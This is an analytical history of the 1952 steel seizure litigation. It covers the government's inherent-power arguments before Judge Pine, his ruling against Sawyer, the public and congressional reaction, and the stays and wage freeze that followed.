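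Even if Baldridge was right that the President has all the executive power, he still had to show that seizing a private company's mills is an executive act. In the *Myers* opinion, Taft had described executive power as "general administrative control of those executing the laws," which covers dismissing a postmaster but much less clearly covers seizing a steel company when no law calls for it. Pine (1952) took this view of *Myers* in his 29 April ruling, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He added that in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous Supreme Court had disapproved any broader remarks in Taft's opinion that conflicted with its own opinion. Pine also held that the power to take property for public use belongs to Congress.

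Tuttle objected to the idea that a president inherits leftover power. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people whatever powers the Constitution does not delegate to the federal government, so none should be left over. The Constitution also authorizes Congress to make the laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out every federal power, including the President's. Bromley thought this the most important clause in the case. It gives Congress the job of providing any new way of carrying out the President's duties that an emergency requires.

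The comparison with self-defense also fails. Although a person who kills an attacker can act without permission, a court may decide afterwards whether the danger was real and the force reasonable. If emergency power worked like self-defense, Pine would have been entitled to review the seizure in the same way, which Baldridge denied.

Baldridge also argued that the companies had to prove that the President lacked the power, because they were asking for an injunction. He knew of no case in which a court had enjoined executive action that rested on the Constitution rather than on a statute. Putting the burden on the companies makes sense if the President can do anything that no rule forbids. In his ruling, Pine instead treated the President as having only the powers that the Constitution or a statute gives him, so the government had to point to one.

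### Sawyer as the President's "alter ego"

Baldridge also argued that Pine could not issue an injunction even if the seizure was illegal. He said that courts cannot restrain the President, and that the seizure was the President's act because Truman had ordered it and Sawyer, his "alter ego," was only handling the mechanical details. On this view, the President was an indispensable party, meaning that the lawsuit could not go ahead without him, and the companies had no case they could bring because they could not sue him.

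Baldridge distinguished this argument from the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Courts had long avoided that rule with a legal fiction, which he described fairly. If an officer exceeds his statutory authority or acts under an unconstitutional statute, a court can treat him as a private wrongdoer instead of as the government. Baldridge agreed with Pine that there were many such cases, but said they involved officers acting under statutes, while Sawyer had acted under the President's constitutional powers. Pine asked whether having no statute put Sawyer on a "preferred plane," and Baldridge said that it did.

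Baldridge's argument gives the most protection to the official with the least legal authority. A judge could have stopped Sawyer if he had misread a seizure law, but not when Congress had passed no such law. This position came from Baldridge's view that the Constitution gave the President the power directly, without any role for Congress. But that assumes that the President had the power, which was the question in dispute.

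The steel companies' lawyers also cited old cases. Kiendl described *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, and the President ordered the navy to seize ships sailing from them too. The Supreme Court held a captain who had seized a ship sailing from a French port liable to its owner. Wilson relied on *United States v. Lee* (1882), in which Robert E. Lee's son sued the officers who held the family's Arlington estate for the government. The Court rejected the officers' claim that acting on the executive's authority made them immune.

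The companies cited *Williams v. Fanning* (1947) to argue that the President was not an indispensable party. Under that case, a superior has to be part of the lawsuit only if the court's order would require him to do something. An order telling Sawyer to return the mills would not have required anything from Truman. Baldridge replied that Truman could immediately appoint someone else to run them, or run them himself. Pine said they would cross that bridge when they came to it. He was probably right not to worry, since a judge could enjoin the next appointee too, and Truman was not going to manage 85 companies himself.

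Baldridge repeatedly tried to show that Sawyer was acting for the President. On Thursday, when Baldridge said that he himself was acting for the Chief Executive, Pine replied that, according to the court's record, Baldridge was Charles Sawyer's lawyer. On Friday, Baldridge read out a letter that Sawyer had written two days earlier, promising to submit any wage changes to Truman for approval, and called it a clear sign of the relationship. Pine asked if the letter wasn't self-serving.

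When Pine asked for a court decision supporting this claim, Baldridge cited *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). Congress had passed the Reconstruction Acts, which placed most of the defeated Southern states under military government. Mississippi considered the acts unconstitutional and asked the Supreme Court to stop President Andrew Johnson and the general in charge of the state from enforcing them. The Court refused to issue an injunction against the President in the performance of his official duties.

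Pine noticed at once that *Mississippi v. Johnson* involved no seizure, and that Mississippi had sued the President by name, whereas the steel companies had sued Sawyer. In his ruling, Pine relied on the second point and cited later decisions in which the Supreme Court had let courts enjoin executive officers who exceeded their authority. Johnson was also enforcing laws that Congress had passed over his veto, while Truman was not enforcing any law. The passage that Baldridge read aloud weakened his own argument, because after stating that courts cannot restrain Congress or the President, the justices added that the acts of both, "when performed," are in proper cases open to judicial examination. Mississippi had tried to stop the enforcement of a law in advance, but Truman had held the mills for more than two weeks by the time Pine heard the case. As Wilson pointed out, the Court had also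 expressly left open whether a president might ever have to obey a court order to carry out a simple duty imposed by law, so the rule was not as absolute as Baldridge claimed, even for suits against the President himself.

### A coal mine that nobody called illegal

Pine asked whether any court had ever approved a seizure that Congress had not authorized. Baldridge pointed to the list of earlier seizures in his brief. When Pine said he meant seizures that courts had approved, Baldridge did not know of any. Pine told him that a man who steals your wallet does not create a precedent for taking wallets.

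Baldridge's best candidate for a precedent was *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). Franklin Roosevelt had seized the coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, before Congress passed its wartime seizure law. Pewee later sued, and the Supreme Court made the government compensate it. Baldridge told Pine on Friday that the Court had held the seizure lawful. Pine asked if he was sure, and Baldridge said, "Yes, indeed." Pine thought nobody had raised the issue. Baldridge then conceded that the Court had not ruled on whether the President needed a statute, but still maintained that it had found the seizure valid.

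With Baldridge's permission, Kiendl stood and pointed out that the lower court had specifically stated that the seizure's legality was not an issue. Pine thanked him for confirming his recollection.

Baldridge's reading has some merit. The Fifth Amendment covers only what the government takes, and if an official takes property without authority, the law may not treat it as the government's act at all. A court that awards compensation has therefore, in a sense, assumed that the seizure was authorized. But the company wanted the money and had no reason to call the seizure illegal, because it might then have lost the case. The government could have raised illegality as a complete defense, as Pine observed, but it would have had to say that Roosevelt had broken the law. Because neither side argued the point, the justices had no occasion to decide it, and the case is poor evidence of what they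 would have said if one side had.

The other decision Baldridge named concerned the National War Labor Board. Pine recalled that it depended on a wartime statute, and in his ruling he found that two more cases from the government's brief did too. This left the government with no decision in which a court had considered and upheld a seizure like this one.

### How much the brief had already claimed

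Judge Pine introduced the word "unlimited" in a leading question. Baldridge first gave a narrower answer and agreed only when Pine asked again, saying "I suppose." His own argument also required him to agree, because he had claimed a power to meet any emergency and could not say where it stopped.

Pine's questions do not excuse Baldridge. Before the judge used the word "unlimited," Baldridge had volunteered that Article II gave the President enough power to meet any national emergency. He had a night to reconsider, and on Friday he could have said that he had gone too far. Instead he told Pine that the Constitution does not limit the executive as it limits Congress, that the President is accountable only to the country, and that the President's decisions are conclusive. Pine had prompted the first of these statements with another leading question, but Baldridge made the other two unprompted.

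Much of the claim was already in the government's written brief. *Brief for Armco Steel Corporation and Sheffield Steel Corporation*, which Tuttle, Petigrue and colleagues filed in the Supreme Court the following month, went through the government's brief page by page. On page 28 the government had adopted Theodore Roosevelt's stewardship theory. Two pages later it claimed a "residual power" for the President, and elsewhere it called him "Chief of State," a title that does not appear in the Constitution. Tuttle and Day had read out similar passages on Thursday, including one on page 59 in which the government argued that no court could review the President's finding of an emergency. Baldridge had interrupted Bromley that morning to correct a detail about steel prices, but he did not correct these quotations.

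The Armco lawyers called Baldridge's answers in court a "confirmation and extension" of the brief, which was in their interest but seems about right. The brief contained two qualifications that he left out when he spoke. Roosevelt's formula allows Congress to forbid what the President wants to do, and in a footnote on page 27 the government denied claiming any powers "outside of the Constitution" and conceded that constitutional limits applied. Baldridge could have answered Pine's question about the execution by reading out that footnote.

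It would not have helped him much with the house or the mills. The footnote went on to say that the applicable limit in this case was the duty to pay just compensation. That duty determines what the government owes after it takes property, but does not stop the President from taking it. Day had told Pine that the same theory would let a president seize the oil and coal industries, and Tuttle had added radio and television stations. For property, then, the written claim was about as broad as the one Baldridge accepted aloud. Pine seems to have thought so too. To leave no doubt about the government's claim, he quoted its brief, in which the government said it could not see how Article II limited the President's power "to meet all emergencies."

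Baldridge told Pine on Friday that the President's immunity from suit was only an additional reason for refusing the injunction, and that his main argument was the balance of equities. Justice Black's summary in the Supreme Court reflects this. He reported that the government had claimed an inherent power to seize the mills, and had argued "in any event" that the companies had not shown the kind of harm that justifies an injunction. He did not use the word "unlimited." Baldridge ended by urging Pine to leave the matter where it was, because the wage and price agencies had been working on it for months. Pine asked him why the companies were in court if they were as comfortable under the seizure as he claimed, and Baldridge said he thought it was a game.

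## The public reaction and the government's first retreat

Truman had faced a version of Pine's question a week before Baldridge did. At a press conference on 17 April, a visiting member of the American Society of Newspaper Editors asked whether the inherent powers that let him take over steel mills would also let him take over newspapers and radio stations. According to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1952), he answered that "under similar circumstances" a president "has to act for whatever is for the best of the country."

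Truman did not quite say he could seize newspapers, but he didn't rule it out either. He could have done so without conceding anything in the steel case, because the First Amendment protects the press and has nothing to do with steel.

Press conference rules barred reporters from quoting the President without permission, and that day he gave it only for his opening statement. Newspapers therefore printed what they took him to mean, which made the remark harder to contain. The next day, the Courier News of Blytheville, Arkansas, wrote in *Editors Want Truman To Clarify Statement About Seizing Press* (1952) that the remark "implied he felt he had the right" to take over newspapers and radio stations.

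Truman's press secretary, Joseph Short, told reporters that the question was "purely academic and hypothetical" and that he had nothing to add, according to Time's *The Answer Man*. The next day Truman joked to a group of Protestant editors that he didn't know whether he had given the right answers. On Saturday, 19 April, the society's outgoing president, Alexander Jones, said in his speech at its annual dinner that a president could not take control of the press.

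Truman tried again at 10:35 on the morning of 24 April, a few hours before Baldridge spoke in Pine's courtroom. He complained of "a lot of hooey" about the press and radio, and said that he had never thought of seizing them and had difficulty imagining it (Truman Library, 1952). But he repeated that a president has "very great inherent powers" in an emergency, and said that a president can't say what he would or would not do until the emergency arrives. When a reporter asked whether there were any limits on a president's actions in an emergency, Truman told him to read his history.

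When another reporter asked which history he meant, Truman listed the Louisiana Purchase, the annexation of Texas, Polk's gains in the West and the purchase of Alaska, and then mentioned Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt. The first four were poor examples because lawmakers had voted for what the president wanted in each case. The Senate approved treaties for Louisiana, Alaska and the land taken from Mexico, and Congress annexed Texas by joint resolution.

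Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* places the newspaper question shortly after Baldridge's argument, but it came a week earlier. So when Baldridge accepted the word "unlimited," he confirmed what editors already feared, and the government had had a week's warning that someone would ask what limits the power had.

### Editorials and advertisements

Many newspapers had turned against the seizure before anyone asked whether the government could seize them too. In *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951* (Hileman, Mikva and colleagues, 2008), a published discussion among former clerks, the moderator quotes several early reactions. The Chicago Daily News called the seizure "leaping socialism," and the New York Daily News wrote that "Hitler and Mussolini would have loved this."

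The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* made a more careful legal point in an editorial reprinted in the City of Torrance archives. It accused Truman of inventing a rule that a president could, in peacetime, seize the property of anyone who disagreed with a government "recommendation" in a labor dispute. "Peacetime" was unfair with a war on in Korea, but the rest was close to the truth, because neither side had been obliged to accept the Wage Stabilization Board's terms, and the order let Sawyer impose them. *The Charlotte News* was less hostile, reminding readers in an editorial that critics had accused Jefferson and Lincoln of exceeding their powers too.

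The steel companies campaigned against the seizure. On 9 April Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, attacked it on national radio and television. At a news conference the next day, according to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project, a reporter asked Truman about Randall's charge that the president had made a corrupt political deal with the CIO, the federation that included the steelworkers' union. The companies also bought newspaper advertisements, and Truman complained about them in writing later that month.

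It is harder to tell what the public thought. Truman wrote that most of the letters he received approved of the seizure, but people who write to a president are not a fair sample. Marshall Small, who was Justice William O. Douglas's clerk that year, remembered Truman's approval rating as about the lowest in a generation. That does not show that the public opposed the seizure, since many people who disliked Truman may also have disliked the steel companies.

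### The response in Congress

Some members of the House wanted to impeach Truman, but the effort came to nothing. The Truman Library's *President Truman's News Conference, April 24, 1952* (1952), a summary of the recording, calls it a "small movement." Asked about it that morning, Truman said that it was politics, that the members had a right to try, and that he had "a pretty good defense." That afternoon Baldridge told Pine that impeachment was one of the two limits on emergency power.

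The attempt in the Senate to deny money for running the mills was more dangerous to the government's case. A ban on funds would probably have changed little at the plants, where the companies' managers were still paying the bills from the companies' own accounts. But even the stewardship theory in the government's brief allowed Congress to forbid a president's actions. If the ban had become law, the companies could have argued that Congress had forbidden the seizure and that Truman therefore lost even under his own lawyers' theory. According to the Truman Library text of his letter to the Senate, he called much of the debate "extreme and misleading" and warned against "paralyzing the operations of the Government in an emergency."

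Congress did pass one law that touched on seizures, the Emergency Powers Interim Continuation Act, which mainly extended some wartime powers to 1 June. Truman signed it on 14 April, six days after taking the mills. Its fifth section provided that nothing in the act should be read as authorizing the government to seize private plants, other than public utilities, under any of the laws it extended. Tuttle and colleagues called this an express prohibition and criticized the government for leaving it out of its brief. That was an overstatement, because the section withheld authority only under certain statutes, and Truman had not claimed authority under any statute. It was still an awkward law for him to have signed so soon after the seizure.

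Senator Wayne Morse proposed a bill closer to what Truman said he wanted. It would recognize emergency powers but make their use more or less subject to ratification by Congress. Truman would not comment on it until it reached his desk. At the same news conference, May Craig, a reporter for a Maine newspaper, told him that people at the Capitol thought written law was one of the greatest protections of liberty and dreaded a move to unwritten powers. She asked if he saw the danger. "Well, of course I do, May," he said, but he added that an emergency had to be met.

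On 30 April, the day after Pine ruled, Truman faced the threat that should have worried him most. Representative Kilburn of New York said at a committee hearing that he thought the House would refuse to extend the Defense Production Act unless Congress changed the act's labor section to prevent another such dispute. Truman had seized the mills partly to protect price controls, and the backlash against the seizure now threatened the act those controls depended on.

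### The letter to C. S. Jones

Truman published his most careful statement about his powers on 27 April, two days after the hearing ended. It was a reply to Charles S. Jones, who ran an aeronautics school in New York and had written to him with questions about his radio address on the seizure. The White House chose the letter as typical of the critical mail and got Jones's permission to publish his questions with the answers.

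Most of the reply, published by the Truman Library (1952), concerns profits and the union shop. Truman conceded that the profits he had given on the radio were before taxes. After taxes, the industry had earned $7.07 a ton in 1951, compared with $6.59 in the three years before the war. That was a rise of about 7 percent, whereas the figures in the radio address implied more than 70 percent. He could reasonably argue that the Board also worked out wages before tax, and that raising prices to cover a company's taxes would pass them on to its customers. Still, anyone who heard only the address would have had a very different idea of the companies' profits.

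Near the end, Truman turned to the Constitution, saying he believed that he had acted within his constitutional powers and had a duty to act. Baldridge had said the same, and had told Pine that the government's powers came solely from the Constitution, so the government's position on this point had not changed.

Truman then wrote that the Constitution limits the President's powers, particularly where its provisions "protect the rights of individuals." This contradicted Baldridge, who on Friday had accepted Pine's summary that the Constitution limited Congress and the courts but not the executive. The footnote in the government's brief had already conceded that the Constitution limits the President, but the only limit it named was the duty to pay compensation. Truman named no specific limit. His phrase about individual rights would have reassured a newspaper editor more than a steel company,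 since he did not suggest that any of those rights could stop him from taking a mill.

Truman also wrote that the courts were examining the legal problems, "as is proper." This was a large change of tone. Baldridge had told Pine that courts could not review even the finding of an emergency, and the government's brief had called the idea of an injunction against the President "somewhat startling." But Truman conceded less than it seemed, because a court can examine a seizure and still have no power to stop it, which was roughly the position Baldridge had reached on Friday. Truman did not say that he would return the mills if a judge told him to.

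Last, Truman was sure that the Constitution did not require him to endanger the nation by letting the mills shut down, which was again the argument from necessity. On Friday, when Pine asked Baldridge if he was arguing for expediency, he had answered that it was "expediency backed by power."

The Justice Department made its own correction in a supplemental memorandum to Pine, saying that it did not claim unlimited power for the President. After both corrections, the government still had no statute authorizing the seizure, and it still argued that a court should not take the mills from Sawyer. It had agreed that the President's power had limits but identified none that would protect the companies' possession of their plants.

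Pine was not persuaded. In his ruling on 29 April, he wrote of the government's "claim to unlimited and unrestrained Executive power." The government later complained to the Supreme Court that he had misconceived its position. It had some grounds, since both Truman and the department had disowned that claim by the time he ruled. But Pine had to decide whether Sawyer could keep the mills, and the government still maintained that he could.

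When the case reached the Court of Appeals, Solicitor General Perlman told the judges that Pine had issued an injunction against the President for the first time in the nation's history. Judge Edgerton said he had thought the injunction was against Sawyer. Perlman replied that Sawyer was acting under the President's order, so in essence Pine had acted against the President. The chief judge understood the government to be suggesting that a court could not stop such an act even if it was illegal, and remarked that nobody had ever told the court that before. Tuttle and colleagues cited this exchange to argue that officials had only been trying to "water down" the claims in the press.

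Reporters also kept asking about seizure. At a news conference on 1 May, Truman said that he had "no ambition to be a dictator" and had only been trying to keep the country running (Truman Library, 1952). A reporter then asked whether he was about to seize the oil industry, which also faced a strike, and the room laughed. Truman said that nobody had brought the matter to him and that he hoped the two sides would settle.

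### Whether the outcry reached the justices

William Rehnquist, who became Chief Justice in 1986, was a 27-year-old clerk to Justice Robert Jackson when the steel case reached the Supreme Court. Hileman and colleagues include a 2002 filmed interview in which he was asked whether public opinion had influenced the decision. "I think it did," he said. He recalled that the government's "extraordinary claims" before Pine had made headlines and caused a press outcry. He thought the government had abandoned the argument long before the Supreme Court heard the case, but had started "off on the wrong foot." He also agreed that people were ambivalent about the Korean War, which had called for few sacrifices at home.

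Rehnquist was in the building and heard from Jackson how the justices had voted, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was speaking fifty years later, and at least one detail looks doubtful. He remembered the government claiming that the President had all the authority of George III except what the Constitution took away. That is a fair caricature of the "residual power" theory, but the exchanges that Tuttle and colleagues quote do not mention the king. Jackson's opinion in the case does, and Rehnquist may have confused the two. He also acknowledged that the hearing before Pine may not have been front-page news outside Washington.

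Small gave more weight to the government's argument than to the headlines. He thought the government had taken a "meat-ax approach" by claiming that the President had whatever power he needed, and that this bothered the justices. He suspected that they might otherwise have looked for a way to avoid the case, but felt that so bold a claim needed an answer. His explanation does not depend on public opinion, because the justices could read Baldridge's answers in the Armco brief, which printed them under headings such as "Unlimited Power."

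Abner Mikva, Justice Sherman Minton's clerk, thought the case would have gone very differently if 70 or 80 percent of the country had approved of Truman. He also remembered a lunch that May at which a clerk asked Justice Felix Frankfurter why the Court was not deciding a school segregation case. Frankfurter asked whether the clerks really wanted such a ruling in an election year. He voted against Truman in the steel case, so at least one member of the majority did think about politics. But his remark was about when to decide a case, and the Court did not delay the steel case. It took the case early and ruled five months before the election.

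The outcry may well have made it easier for the justices to rule against the President, as Rehnquist believed, but it is less likely to have decided any of their votes. Rehnquist recalled that the clerks, who had seen the same headlines, voted on the case at lunch one day and split about evenly.

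## Judge Pine's ruling and the stay that followed

David Pine was the third judge in his courthouse to hear from the steel companies. On the night of the seizure, their lawyers went to Judge Bastian, who would not act until the government had notice. The next morning, Judge Holtzoff refused them a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. The government's early success made Pine's ruling on Tuesday, 29 April, a much bigger shock.

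Pine considered legality first, although the government had asked him to begin by weighing the harms. In three sentences, he found that the Constitution did not expressly give the President power to order the seizure, that this power could not reasonably be implied from the powers it did give, and that Congress had not authorized the seizure. The remaining argument was inherent power, which he understood Baldridge to distinguish from implied power.

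Pine answered that every branch of the federal government gets its power only from the Constitution, so any leftover executive power had to come from Article II. He listed the clauses that might contain it: the grant of executive power, the President's oath, the command of the armed forces and the Take Care Clause. He wrote that they did not, either "singly" or "in the aggregate," let a president take whatever action he thought necessary whenever he found an emergency. He thus rejected the argument that the government would press hardest in the Supreme Court, that several clauses together authorized what no single clause did.

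Pine thought that listing the clauses was enough to refute the claim, and this is the least developed part of his opinion. He never explained why the commander of an army fighting in Korea lacks the power to keep steel coming to it. He came closest when he distinguished the *Prize Cases* (1863), in which the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports. Pine said that decision depended on a state of war, which the government did not claim existed. He described the government's case correctly but left the harder question of an undeclared war to the justices.

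Pine handled two other precedents similarly. *In re Neagle* (1890) concerned a federal marshal who killed a man while protecting a Supreme Court justice, and *In re Debs* (1895) arose from President Cleveland's use of troops in a railroad strike. Pine said that in both cases the Court had traced the President's authority to an express constitutional power. *Debs* fits that description well, since Cleveland was protecting the mails and interstate commerce. *Neagle* fits less well, because no statute had told the marshal to guard the justice, and the Court had read the "laws" in the Take Care Clause broadly enough to cover him.

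### Stewardship, past seizures and eminent domain

Pine rejected Theodore Roosevelt's stewardship theory and adopted the view of Roosevelt's successor, William Howard Taft, as a correct statement of the law. Taft wrote in 1916, between his terms as President and Chief Justice, that a president has no "undefined residuum of power" to use merely because it seems to be in the public interest. Every power must come from a specific grant or be fairly implied in one. Pine said, with deference to Roosevelt, that a government of laws "is constantly at war" with the stewardship theory.

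Solicitor General Philip Perlman replied for the government three days later, when he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952), he pointed out that Taft had not always governed by his own rule. As President, Taft had withdrawn oil lands from private claims without a statute, and the Supreme Court upheld him in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). It was a good retort, though Taft had withheld public land, whereas Truman had seized private property.

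*Midwest Oil* is harder to reconcile with what Pine said about past seizures. The government had argued that presidents had seized property without statutes before, and Pine replied that "repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts" do not make the next one lawful. He did not mention *Midwest Oil*, in which the Supreme Court had given weight to a long practice that Congress knew about and left alone. Perlman relied on the decision and listed seizures that he thought met its test. Besides Lincoln's, they included Woodrow Wilson's seizure of Smith & Wesson during the First World War and twelve by Franklin Roosevelt before Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, the first of them six months before Pearl Harbor.

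Perlman added that Congress had approved some of these seizures afterwards. He quoted Senator Tom Connally, who told the Senate in 1943 that no statute explicitly allowed the government to take plants because of labor trouble, and that Congress should "confirm and ratify, if necessary" what Roosevelt had done. Connally's "if necessary" leaves open whether Roosevelt already had the power, so his speech helps Perlman only a little. Pine was too quick to treat past practice as worthless, but Perlman still had to explain why a practice Congress accepted in 1943 should bind it after it voted down a seizure power in 1947.

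The government's last constitutional argument was that the President has a power in the nature of eminent domain, the power to take property for public use. Pine held that this power belongs to Congress. He quoted *Hooe v. United States* (1910), in which the Supreme Court said that when an officer takes private property without authority from Congress, the taking "is not the act of the Government." He said the government's other cases dealt with armies that took or destroyed property during military operations.

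Perlman thought there was "no substance" to this holding. He argued that the Fifth Amendment, by requiring payment for property, implies a right to take it, and he cited *Kohl v. United States* (1875) among other decisions. In *Kohl*, the Supreme Court held that the federal government has the power of eminent domain, but Congress had told the Treasury to obtain the land in that case, a building site in Cincinnati. The question in 1952 was which branch could decide to use the power, and *Kohl* did not establish that a president could do so alone.

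These rulings were so general that Pine never addressed the separate complaint of E. J. Lavino & Company, which said it did not make steel and had not been a party to the wage dispute.

### Suing Sawyer without suing Truman

Pine then considered whether a court could stop the seizure. The companies had sued Sawyer, not Truman, and Pine held that a court may enjoin an executive officer who acts without statutory authority, exceeds his constitutional authority, or acts under an unconstitutional law. He cited four Supreme Court decisions without describing them.

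*United States v. Lee* (1882), the Arlington case that Wilson had cited at the hearing, is the best illustration of the principle. The government had bought the estate at a wartime tax sale after its tax commissioners refused to accept payment from anyone but the owner in person. The Court found the sale invalid. The officers argued that a suit to remove them was really a suit against the United States, which had not consented to be sued. The justices rejected this argument by five votes to four. They held that if the government had no valid title, its officers were occupying someone else's land and the owner could evict them.

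*Land v. Dollar* (1947) extended the reasoning to company shares. The owners of a steamship line had handed their stock to the Maritime Commission and later said they had only pledged it as security for debts that were now paid. The Commission's members said the government had bought it outright. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could hear the case, because if the owners were right, the officials were holding the stock unlawfully. It added that owners in that position could recover the property itself instead of having to sue for money.

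*Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949) shows the limit of the rule. A company that had bought surplus coal sued to stop a federal official from delivering it to someone else. The Court dismissed the suit because the official had authority to make that decision, even if he had made it wrongly. For such a suit to proceed, the officer must have lacked the power to act.

Under these cases, whether a judge may enjoin an officer depends on whether the officer had authority. Pine therefore had a better reason for starting with the legality of the seizure than the one he gave, which was only that he thought this fundamental issue should come first. The cases also refute Baldridge's claim that an officer acting directly for the President has more protection from an injunction, because the officers at Arlington had also claimed the President's authority.

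### Whether Pine misconceived the government's claim

The Justice Department's memorandum disclaiming unlimited power reached Pine on the day he ruled, and he dealt with it in a footnote. The department now claimed that the President may act "in a grave national emergency such as existed here." Pine said that this tied the claim to the steel case but left the general claim unchanged. He thought the government had to assert the general claim because it had no other defense.

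Perlman told the Supreme Court that Pine was wrong and that the government "of course" did not contend for unlimited power. He wrote that the President could not act outside the fields that belong to the federal government, could not violate the First or Fourth Amendment, and had to pay for what he took. He also found it hard to see what precedent Pine had been looking for, since no court had upheld unlimited power and the government was not asking one to. He denied arguing "in any sense, from expediency," a week after Baldridge had told Pine that his own argument was expediency backed by power.

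The complaint was mostly unfair. The disclaimer described the kind of emergency in which a president may act, but it put no limit on what he may do then, and the government's brief still maintained that no court could review his finding that an emergency existed. A limit that only the President enforces does not restrain him much. Perlman's list of limits was a real improvement, but Pine did not have it on 29 April, and nothing on it would have prevented Sawyer from seizing the mills. Pine's constitutional holding required a clause or a statute that authorized the seizure. Even a limited claim to emergency power fails that test, so the holding did not depend on the word "unlimited."

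Perlman had a better case against Pine's weighing of the harms. Pine wrote that even a strike would injure the public less than a court's recognition of "unlimited and unrestrained" power. If the government was claiming a narrower power, Pine should have given less weight to the harm of recognizing it.

### A three-day strike and a divided court

The union called a strike fifteen minutes after Pine filed his opinion. By midnight, according to Perlman, about 650,000 workers had left plants that produced 95 percent of the country's steel. Perlman thought the reason was legal as well as economic. While the government lawfully held the mills, the workers were its employees and could not strike, but Pine had just ruled that the seizure was unlawful.

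On 30 April Pine signed the injunctions and refused to suspend them. He had at first left out U.S. Steel, which had asked only for a wage freeze, because freezing wages while Sawyer kept the mills would have implied that the seizure might be valid. He offered the company the same injunction as the others if it dropped that request, and it received one.

The government went straight to the Court of Appeals, where all nine judges heard several hours of argument that afternoon. They voted five to four to grant a stay suspending Pine's injunctions. The stay ran until 4:30 on Friday, 2 May, and would continue if anyone had asked the Supreme Court by then to take the case.

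In *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co. et al. and Nine Other Cases* (Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues, 1952), the majority said there was "at least a serious question" whether Pine was right, but did not say he was wrong. The majority relied mainly on *United States v. Russell* (1871), which Pine had not discussed. In *Russell*, the Supreme Court said that an officer may take private property in time of war or "immediate and impending public danger" if the government pays for it. Because defense officials warned of grave harm and the companies faced a loss of money, the majority thought the mills should stay in government hands for the time being.

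*Russell* was a better precedent than most of those Baldridge had offered, because the justices had written of impending danger as well as war. But the same passage requires that the emergency "be shown to exist" before it can justify the taking, and the appeals judges examined Sawyer's sworn evidence for that purpose. The government's strongest authority therefore contradicted its claim that no court could review the President's finding.

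The companies returned to the court on 1 May and asked it to add one condition to the stay, that Sawyer not change wages or working conditions while he held the mills. They lost by the same five-to-four vote. Perlman promised that Sawyer would change nothing for the moment, but according to the companies' petition to the Supreme Court (Gall, Wilson and colleagues, 1952), the promise lasted only until Perlman filed his own petition, which was due by Friday afternoon.

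Truman used the stay to end the strike. In telegrams dated 1 May, he told Philip Murray, the union's president, and the heads of six steel companies that the government could now keep operating the mills. He asked them to help restore production and to meet him on Saturday morning. Murray ordered the men back, and Perlman (1952) told the Supreme Court in *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondent* that they were returning. Perlman warned that any change in the terms of the stay would "probably result in a new crisis."

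### The Supreme Court's condition

Both sides wanted the Supreme Court to take the case before the Court of Appeals had ruled on it. This was an unusual request from the companies, which had won, but the stay kept them from benefiting from the ruling. The government's position was odder, because Perlman argued both that Pine should never have reached the constitutional question and that the justices should settle it at once. Gall, Wilson and colleagues (1952) remarked in *Memorandum on Behalf of Respondents* that he was moving "in two directions at once."

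At ten on Saturday, 3 May, Truman met the two sides in the Cabinet Room. He told them that new terms of employment were ready and that the government would order them into effect "on Monday morning, or as soon as we can get ready," according to the Truman Library's *Remarks at a Meeting With Steel Industry and Labor Leaders* (1952). He said that neither side would like the terms, but that he would have no choice if they could not agree. He then left them with his assistant John Steelman to negotiate.

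That same day the Supreme Court took the case, set argument for 12 May and kept Pine's injunctions on hold, so Sawyer could stay in the mills. But the Court forbade him to change any term or condition of employment unless the companies and the union both agreed. Justice Burton, joined by Justice Frankfurter, would have let the Court of Appeals hear the case first because he thought soundness mattered more than speed, but both joined the order on wages.

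The order took away the administration's best means of pressing the companies to settle, the threat that Sawyer would raise wages himself. Truman had just set a date for carrying out that threat. Sawyer could now raise wages only with the companies' consent, and they had no reason to give it while the case was pending.

The union lost more, because its members were working for the government again and could not strike, and the government could no longer give them a raise. Gall and colleagues had acknowledged in their memorandum that "the strike threat will not be available" during this period. They thought the arrangement fair because the Court would rule soon, after which the union could strike for back pay if it won nothing else. In the meantime the companies could sell steel while paying the old wage rates.

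This was very close to what Truman had seized the mills to avoid. *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (Truman, 1952), delivered on 10 June, repeated his objection to Taft-Hartley that under an 80-day injunction the companies would have "nothing to lose and everything to gain" by delay. The same was true of his own seizure after 3 May, except that it lasted weeks instead of 80 days.

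The talks ended on 4 May without a settlement. Truman later blamed the number and size of the differences between the parties, and the quarrel over prices might well have prevented a settlement anyway. But the order very likely made some difference, since it removed the Monday deadline on the first day of bargaining. Perlman had predicted a new stoppage, but the men stayed at work under the frozen terms until the Court ruled on 2 June.

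At the hearing, Pine had offered the government extra time in return for this same wage freeze, but Baldridge had turned him down. Eight days later, Sawyer was under an order to leave wages alone, and the government also had Pine's opinion against it.

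## The government's arguments against an injunction

In his written opposition, filed on 25 April, Baldridge gave five reasons for refusing the companies an injunction. Three concerned the emergency, inherent power and the claim that courts can never restrain the President, while the other two did not depend on the Constitution.

The government's lawyers relied on old rules about injunctions. A court normally orders a wrongdoer to pay damages. An injunction, which orders him to stop, is an exceptional remedy, available only when money would not be enough, that is, when the plaintiff has no "adequate remedy at law." To get one before trial, the plaintiff must also show that he would suffer more without the order than others would suffer because of it, a test called the balance of equities.

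The government argued that the companies did not qualify for an injunction. It said they faced no irreparable harm, because their own managers were still running the mills and they could sue the United States for any losses. It also said a strike would hurt the country far more than government control would hurt the companies. Since courts avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, the government argued, District Judge David Pine should have denied the injunction without ruling on whether the seizure was constitutional.

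### Judge Holtzoff's refusal

This argument worked the first time Baldridge used it. On 9 April, less than a day after the seizure, lawyers for Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem asked Judge Alexander Holtzoff for a temporary restraining order. Holtzoff weighed the harms and refused from the bench. He thought that an order against Sawyer would in effect be an order against the President, and that the companies had not shown an injury serious enough to justify one.

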